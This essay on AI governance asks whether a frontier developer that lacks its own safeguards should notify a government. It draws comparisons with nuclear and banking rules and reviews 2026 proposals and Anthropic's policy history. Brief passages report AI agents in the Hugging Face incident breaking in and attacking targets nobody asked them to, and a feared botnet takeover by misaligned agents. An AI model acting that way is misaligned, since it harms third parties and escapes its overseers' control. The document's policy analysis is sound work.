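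If a shutdown would itself create unnecessary risk, for instance by disturbing a stable plant when the repair needs only a few more hours, an operator can ask NRC staff not to enforce the limit for a short time, usually no more than 14 days. The staff can decide over the telephone, and the operator then confirms the request in writing. The operator must explain the cause, why it thinks continued operation is safe, and how it is compensating for the missing equipment. Under the staff's guidance, the extra running time should add no more than about 5 in 10 million to the probability of core damage.

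The operator's deadline still applies while it waits for an answer, so it has to shut down if the NRC refuses or takes too long. That gives it a strong incentive to send the agency everything the agency needs, an incentive that a developer with no deadline lacks.

### How regulators deal with a weak bank

A bank's capital, roughly what its owners would have left after it paid its debts, absorbs losses before depositors do. After hundreds of American banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s, many critics blamed regulators for letting weak ones carry on in the hope that they would recover. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action (now 12 U.S.C. § 1831o), which limits regulators' freedom to wait.

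The table gives the main steps. The first two ratios compare total capital with assets weighted by risk, and the last compares tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, with all assets. Regulators also check other ratios, and a bank falls into the lower category if it fails any of them.

| Category | Capital | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank files a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and the regulator generally decides on it within 60 days. The bank may not grow freely or expand into new business. |
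| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator must take at least one further measure, such as forcing the bank to raise capital or merge, limiting its growth, or replacing its directors. Senior executives need permission for bonuses and pay rises. |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Within 90 days the regulator must place the bank in receivership or conservatorship, in which an outside body takes control, or document why another action would work better. |

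The regulator can choose another action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees, and must make the case again every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is a bank that has positive net worth, is following an approved plan, is clearly improving, and is certified as viable by the heads of both agencies.

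Regulators still have choices under this rule, but they have to justify leniency, and each delay expires. The bank's managers know what will happen at each level, so they have reason to raise money before the bank reaches the next one.

The rule works only if the ratios measure the danger. Silicon Valley Bank was classed as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023. Its depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and the California regulator closed it the next morning. The steps in the table would not have helped, because the bank's ratios had not triggered even the first one. Fixed triggers therefore need to be combined with a general power to act, which the California regulator had.

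### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers have decades of data on how often diesel generators fail, and accountants broadly agree on how to measure capital, but no one has a comparable measure of the risk from an AI model. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds in words, such as the ability to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers", and two honest testers could disagree about whether a model has reached one. A law that combined that phrase with a 37-hour deadline would probably be challenged in court.

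But it is easier to establish whether a developer has the required safeguards than how much risk its model poses. An inspector doesn't have to forecast a catastrophe to check whether staff can copy the weights to an outside computer, just as an inspector doesn't have to forecast one to check whether a diesel generator is broken. The standards for checking safeguards are not ready, however. Google DeepMind points out that RAND describes its own security benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

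The company also takes the opposite approach to the NRC's. It says it may choose the specific safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. That is reasonable for a technology that changes so quickly, but it means the developer and the authority would be working out the remedy after the problem arose.

An AI developer that stops may lose its lead to a foreign company that no US agency can stop. By contrast, a reactor in Ohio does not become more dangerous because a reactor in another country keeps running, and closing a bank doesn't give its foreign competitors a powerful technology. The risk of losing a lead is a drawback of any automatic halt, but it is smaller if the halt is short, and smaller still if the alternative is that a foreign state steals the model.

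Software can also be copied. Once operators have cooled a reactor, the danger falls a great deal, and they know how to keep it low. When a developer switches off a model, the weights remain, and a thief who already has them can still run it. An automatic response for AI would therefore have to secure the weights as well as stop the model's use, and it would have to start before a theft.

The older regimes also depend on officials who can observe operations directly. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and federal examiners work inside the largest banks. An AI agency that relied only on the developer's notice could not tell whether the developer should have given it a week earlier.

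### The invented case, day by day

Suppose the hypothetical developer is four months ahead of its rival and its model triples the speed of AI research. The table compares what might happen if the developer only sends a notice with what might happen under a default hold, a rule that keeps the model out of use until an authority answers. The durations are guesses, though the early delays are similar to those after the release of Mythos.

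| Day | Notice alone | Notice with a default hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests show that the model can do the research teams' work. Staff keep using it. | The same result starts the hold. Staff stop using the model for research, delete spare copies of the weights and move the rest to an isolated cluster. |
| 1 | Executives discuss what to tell the government. | The developer sends a standard form, which covers where the weights are and who can reach them. |
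| 7 | The developer estimates its security gap at a year and writes to CAISI. | Testers with clearances and a signed access agreement are already at work. |
| 21 | Officials and company lawyers are still agreeing who will test the model. | Testers give a preliminary view. Officials have asked the rival about its own model and security. |
| 30 | Testing starts. | The authority must allow limited use, extend the hold or end it. |
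| 60 | Testers confirm the developer's results. Officials ask about the rival. | If the authority extended the hold, it reviews its decision. |
| 75 | The government sends its first order, perhaps about foreign staff. | Security work continues. |
| 120 | The rival has a comparable model, with security no better. | The rival reaches the threshold, and the same rule applies to it if it is American. |

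With a notice alone, the developer would have used the model for 75 days before the first order. If progress ran at three times the usual speed, that would be about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. By then the developer might have built a better model, and officials would be deciding about the old one. A thief would also have had 75 days to steal weights that were spread across machines in use.

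The hold would have to cover internal use, because no release is planned. It should also exempt testing and security work, since the model might help its developer close the gap sooner.

A 30-day hold would use up a quarter of the developer's lead. A company that expected this might avoid the tests that could trigger the hold, or set its threshold a little higher. The nuclear and banking rules reduce that temptation because someone other than the company set the limits and inspects for breaches. An AI hold that depended on the developer's own tests and thresholds would be much easier to avoid.

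Someone also has to decide what happens if the authority does not answer. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must generally wait 30 days after notifying the government, but can then go ahead if officials do nothing. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. If an AI hold expired in the same way, the model would return to use if CAISI was too overwhelmed to respond. If the hold continued until the agency replied, CAISI, with its $10 million budget, could stop a company for months without ever deciding to. The NRC can safely make shutdown the default because it has people on call to answer, so an AI agency would need the same capacity to use that stricter rule.

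On day 30 the authority would still face the hardest question, whether to keep the model out of research for another 11 months. A hold gives it better information and keeps the model from running while it decides. It might allow a few staff to do some research on the isolated cluster. But if it wants the weights to be safe from leading states before normal work resumes, it has to either accept that the rival will probably catch up or impose the same limit on the rival.

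### Published proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal rules in June 2026 but disagreed on whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop a model. Under OpenAI's proposal, the outside evaluator cannot block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The think tank added that most of what the system would need to work, including defined thresholds and assessment bodies, did not exist yet.

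Anthropic (2026) described several ways for an agency to block or deter unsafe models. In one, the agency could act only if it found a violation from a fixed list:

- the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations;
- its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator lacked enough time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place.

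The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It would normally need a court's approval. If a catastrophe were imminent, it might first impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. As with the banking rule, officials could not act simply because they thought a model was dangerous.

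In the invented case, the agency would probably learn about the security gap, because developers would have to report the kinds of weakness their security tests found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 15 days even if nobody had been hurt, which California does not require. But weak security is not itself a listed violation, so the agency would need an assessment that the chance of theft made the model a catastrophic risk. The proposed remedies also mostly concern deployment.

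Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow or stop its system. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

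This would make an order quick to carry out, but officials would still have to decide whether to give it. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would not cover the invented developer's model. It might not have covered the start of the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill, because that breach began in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model.

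Amodei has come closest to proposing a default hold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, outlines principles for a federal law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an agency could extend the period substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period.

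The invented developer would have to wait under this rule whether or not it sent a notice. But 60 to 90 days is much shorter than its security gap, and its rival would still be at least a month behind when the wait ended. Another of Amodei's principles would cover the rest of the year. An agency would set capability thresholds and the protections required at each one, and would block training or use of a model without those protections, even if the danger was not imminent. That would be close to the NRC's approach, and it would apply to the rival too.

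The principles are an outline, and critics doubt that a law based on them would bind companies. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily game its risk reports, and that testing and auditing are ineffective unless bad results have consequences. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised full employee-like access to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the companies, but have not provided it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites safety experts who think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI outright and has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

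An automatic rule would spare an agency from inventing a response in a few days, but someone would still have to write the thresholds, test the models and hear requests for exceptions. Amodei would have CAISI, which has no permanent director, set the thresholds.

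## Is informing a government a reasonable fallback?

The agencies that would receive a notice are poorly prepared to respond to it, but a developer that cannot meet its own safeguards has only imperfect options. Supporters of informing a government argue that one company may achieve little by halting alone, and that only a government can make its rivals halt too. Critics answer that a notice lets the developer continue while appearing to have handed the problem to someone else.

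### The case for telling a government

The argument goes back to 2023, when METR worked on the idea of safety frameworks with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. In its first post about them, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, METR considered what might happen if careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead.

METR suggested an exception for this situation. A developer could keep training more capable models if it believed other companies' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with authorities on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

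Anthropic's version was much narrower at first. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception into the clause that became footnote 17, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

Supporters of such a clause doubt that one developer halting alone would do much good, because a foreign state could steal a comparable model from a rival instead. The 2023 forum post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argues that a global, enforced pause that also covered computing hardware could reduce risk significantly, but that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects.

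Karnofsky thinks one company halting alone could even make regulation less likely. He expected that in the politics of early 2026, a halt by Anthropic would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company is more credible asking for limits on everyone when it is ahead.

A government can also do things that no company can, such as requiring rivals to meet the same standard and helping with security. RAND's highest security level, level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that wants such help has to tell officials why it needs it.

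### What Anthropic expected and what it found

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it explained how it had hoped the old one would influence others. If a model reached an important threshold, such as the ability to support the production of biological weapons from start to finish, Anthropic would put the safeguards in place itself, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone, and hoped that by then the dangers would be clear enough for governments to help.

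Anthropic judged that its policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks. Models had approached thresholds, and the tests could not show whether they had passed them.

In biology, for example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic acknowledged that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

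Anthropic was also disappointed with governments, writing that they had acted slowly on AI safety, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to make much progress at the federal level. It still thought effective government action was necessary and achievable, but now saw it as a long-term project that would not happen by itself as models crossed thresholds.

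The assessment weakens the most hopeful argument for notices, that evidence from a crossed threshold will persuade officials to act. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this assessment, since it was explaining why it had dropped commitments, but the account also reflects somewhat badly on its own forecasts. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic had managed to apply the required safeguards itself, so officials had little urgent work to do. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a company that plainly could not protect a model. The restrictions on Fable 5 four months later suggest that officials can move quickly when they know of a concrete weakness.

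Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, took a bleaker view in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that the original approach had always depended heavily on turning companies' policies into regulation, and that this had become extremely unlikely. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law, so he was perhaps too pessimistic. But that law mostly holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, and it does not require the ambitious safeguards or pauses that Karnofsky found missing from earlier regulation.

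### Public requests for help with slowing down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

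Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. Thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Thezvi supports it too, arguing that unless companies and governments lay the groundwork in advance, they will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means.

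*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked companies in September to slow down immediately, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

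Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies. Amodei wrote that some forms of cooperation between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

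He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The letter and the essay asked governments to build the powers and procedures that would make a notice useful. Neither reported that a particular model lacked its required safeguards, as a notice would. Both requests were public, so legislators and voters could respond, not just the responsible official.

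National leaders were unenthusiastic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed everyone equally could help preserve Anthropic's lead. This doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a good reason for public officials to set the limits. Amodei seems to accept some of this, since Thezvi quotes him as writing in November that nobody should trust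 self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Does a notice let the developer carry on?

A developer that informs a government and keeps using its model has not made anyone safer. Its executives may also feel less responsible, because they can tell themselves, and later a court or the public, that officials knew. Such a developer could run its model for months while it waited for an answer, and might take the silence as consent.

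GovAI raises a related concern about Anthropic's Risk Reports. A pause would have credibly shown that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. GovAI expects a much weaker reaction to a report in which a company finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies deployment. A confidential letter to an official would probably have even less effect.

Supporters can reply that a notice need not transfer responsibility. Under METR's exception, a developer had to admit that its own work was unsafe and remain accountable for the decision to proceed. Legislators could also specify that informing an official is no defence in a lawsuit. Similarly, Amodei does not think that complying with AI legislation in general should protect companies from liability.

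Supporters can also question whether a company that didn't notify the government would really halt instead. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would, on its own, slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. If he is right, the company would more likely carry on without telling anyone. The delays in 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept a few weeks, but the hypothetical developer would need a year. This reply is much weaker for a company that might otherwise have halted, because a notice could give it an easier way out.

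### Will officials do anything?

Officials may ignore a notice, lack the power to act on it or prefer that the company press ahead. In a forum exchange about an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, one participant asked where in government an Anthropic employee could go with concerns about how the policy was being implemented. A commenter on Anthropic's side answered that this was mostly a question for governments, and that it was unclear why a government would get involved in a private organisation's voluntary commitments.

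The questioner replied that employees should be able to report a national security risk whether or not the company had broken a promise. It makes sense for a notice to focus on the risk too, because an official has much more reason to care that a foreign state could steal a dangerous model than that a company has missed its own target. The commenter's point is also weaker now that California can sue a large developer for breaking its own published framework.

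A lack of political will is harder to overcome. In June, Amodei compared politics with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who is wise but very slow (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). He later argued that companies should set standards together while governments work on laws, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

American voters seem to want stronger AI safety rules than their leaders do. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many votes at today's level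 of concern without weakening a bill until it is not especially useful.

The best reply is that officials can do useful things without ordering a halt, such as helping to protect the weights, testing the model and asking the rival about its own security. A written warning also makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them. A developer could inform legislators as well as an agency. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress itself, which would give the information to people who do not work for the president. An incident report would still come too late for the invented developer unless the law also required reports of missing safeguards.

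### Should a notice be secret?

If a notice is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the company sent it, what it contained or what officials did with it, so they cannot criticise a misleading notice or a poor response. GovAI complains that even with Anthropic's published Risk Reports, the company is largely "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. A secret notice would give outsiders less information than those reports do.

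A full public account of weak security would help thieves. A developer could publish the main finding and send the details privately, but in the hypothetical case even the main finding would attract thieves. That developer might do better to close the gap first, then publish the notice along with the date it informed the government. The public could then judge both the company and the officials, though not in time to influence either.

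Outside review is another compromise. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's June proposals for legislation, would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. An evaluator could confirm that a company had told the government the truth without revealing where its defences were weak. The proposals also partly answer GovAI's criticism that Anthropic, which said the problem required collective action, was not pushing hard enough for regulation.

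### Could the government want the model for itself?

An official who learns that a company can automate AI research may see a military or intelligence advantage rather than a danger. This worry is realistic because the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026 to get the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms. A government could learn from a notice exactly which model to ask for, at a time when the company was least able to refuse because it had just asked for help.

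Supporters can reply that keeping a model secret from one's own government may protect it from the wrong people. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. If so, the hypothetical developer's silence would keep the model from its own government, while the Chinese government could still steal it.

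This reply is fairly persuasive for theft, where the danger comes from another state. It is less persuasive if the danger is that any powerful user, including the developer's own government, could abuse the model. A company can reduce that risk by informing a civilian testing body as well as the defence department, or a committee in Congress as well as the executive. But the departments may share the information, as the Commerce Department's roles in both testing and export control suggest, and the company has no say in what they do with it.

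### Who decides when a notice is due?

In most of the promises, the developer decides whether it has to send a notice. Karnofsky describes what such decisions were like at Anthropic under its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the abilities in question, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want that pressure to continue.

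A company should find it easier to admit a problem if the only consequence is a notice to the government. Karnofsky makes this argument about Risk Reports, which he thinks people can write more honestly when a particular finding no longer has drastic consequences. This may be the best argument for requiring notice without a halt, because companies could disclose more under a less severe rule.

However, the argument depends on officials doing little. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to an order that took Anthropic's products offline within hours. Developers who expect a similar response to their own notices will feel the pressure Karnofsky describes, while those who expect no response may report more freely, but to little effect.

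Outside evaluators could partly resolve this by checking whether the developer has crossed a threshold. They would need employee-like access, which thezvi says companies have promised but not yet provided.

Others would attach a halt to the trigger. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, the proposed scheme has four versions:

- developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure;
- developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions;
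- one auditor tests several developers' models, and they agree to pause if any model fails a set of tests;
- the law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they discover dangerous abilities.

Under the auditor's version, a company would gain less by hiding its own result, because a rival's failure could stop it anyway. The version backed by law would suit the hypothetical developer best, because a rival about to catch up has no reason to join a voluntary agreement.

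A company can also change its promise. One commenter under Karnofsky's post argued that a company has not committed to a pause if it can remove the commitment whenever it likes. The commenter also recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Karnofsky answers that the rewrite took a year of effort after he began pushing for it in February 2025, so Anthropic could hardly revise its policy at will. But nearly all the resistance seems to have come from inside the company. A promise to inform a government is no safer, and Anthropic removed its own in the same rewrite. A legal duty would be harder to remove.

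### Disagreements about facts

Critics and defenders disagree partly because they make different predictions, including about whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all show restraint but each has a reason not to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies this way. If the description is right, a government could help just by enforcing an agreement the companies already want.

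In February, Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma description because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. That would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma, so his point seems to be that these companies wouldn't want a joint slowdown either. If so, a government would have to impose one.

Later events have given some support to both sides. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. He, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's September essay. But expressing support is easy, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding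 a release would do nothing about the invented developer's model.

Karnofsky and GovAI also disagree about how others would react to a pause. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a pause during that period would look like a false alarm. GovAI agrees that there is a collective problem, but thinks a pause could have drawn attention to it. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no leading company has made a long pause for this reason.

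The table shows what evidence ought to make each side reconsider.

| Question | Evidence against relying on a notice | Evidence in favour of a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does one company's halt help? | Rivals also slow down, or adopt the missing safeguard | Rivals use the time to catch up, with weaker safeguards |
| Do officials act before any harm? | A developer reports missing safeguards, and officials do nothing before a rival catches up | Officials respond by helping to secure the weights or by restraining both companies |
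| Do developers report honestly? | Outside evaluators find a threshold crossing that the company did not report | Evaluators with full access to several companies find their reports accurate |
| Does a notice replace a halt? | Company records show that executives dropped plans to stop once they had told an official | Companies that send notices also restrict the model while they wait |

Much of this evidence would be confidential, so the two sides could keep disagreeing even after the events that should have settled the matter. Evidence on the first question is easier to see. Anthropic has postponed training its next model and adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays Reuters' observation that the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. Even so, if OpenAI and Google adopted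 similar waits without a law, that would be some evidence that one company's restraint can spread. If they used the time to overtake Anthropic, Karnofsky's position would look stronger.

### Disagreements about values

Better evidence would not settle everything. Karnofsky wants to get the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks policies that hurt business too much will provoke a backlash and achieve less. Some critics think it is wrong for a company to impose a serious danger on the public at all, even if a rival would otherwise impose a greater one. On that view, the hypothetical developer should stop even if stopping doesn't lower the total risk. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, both for its consequences and for other reasons, but he does not want to commit to one in advance.

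Karnofsky and his critics in the discussion also disagree about promises. He wants people to judge a revised policy on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. His critics think the loosening itself is wrong, because people had relied on what Anthropic's employees told them. Someone who shares the critics' view will want a legal duty to notify, however sensible a company's reasons for changing its policy.

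Many people on both sides agree that elected governments, not companies, should decide how much risk the public has to accept. They disagree about what should happen until the government decides. Defenders of notices can argue that a company respects public authority by informing the government. Critics can argue that respecting that authority would mean keeping the model switched off until the government answers. This disagreement matters most when the government is slow, because what the company does in the meantime may then decide the outcome.

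Finally, people disagree about how the dangers of AI compare with those of losing a lead. In November, Amodei wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei would notice in time if he were wrong.

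Thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would separate the factual dispute from the dispute about values. If he would support such a pause, a verifiable agreement with China could change his mind. If he would still oppose it because of the benefits he expects from AI, no evidence about what China or his rivals would do could persuade him.
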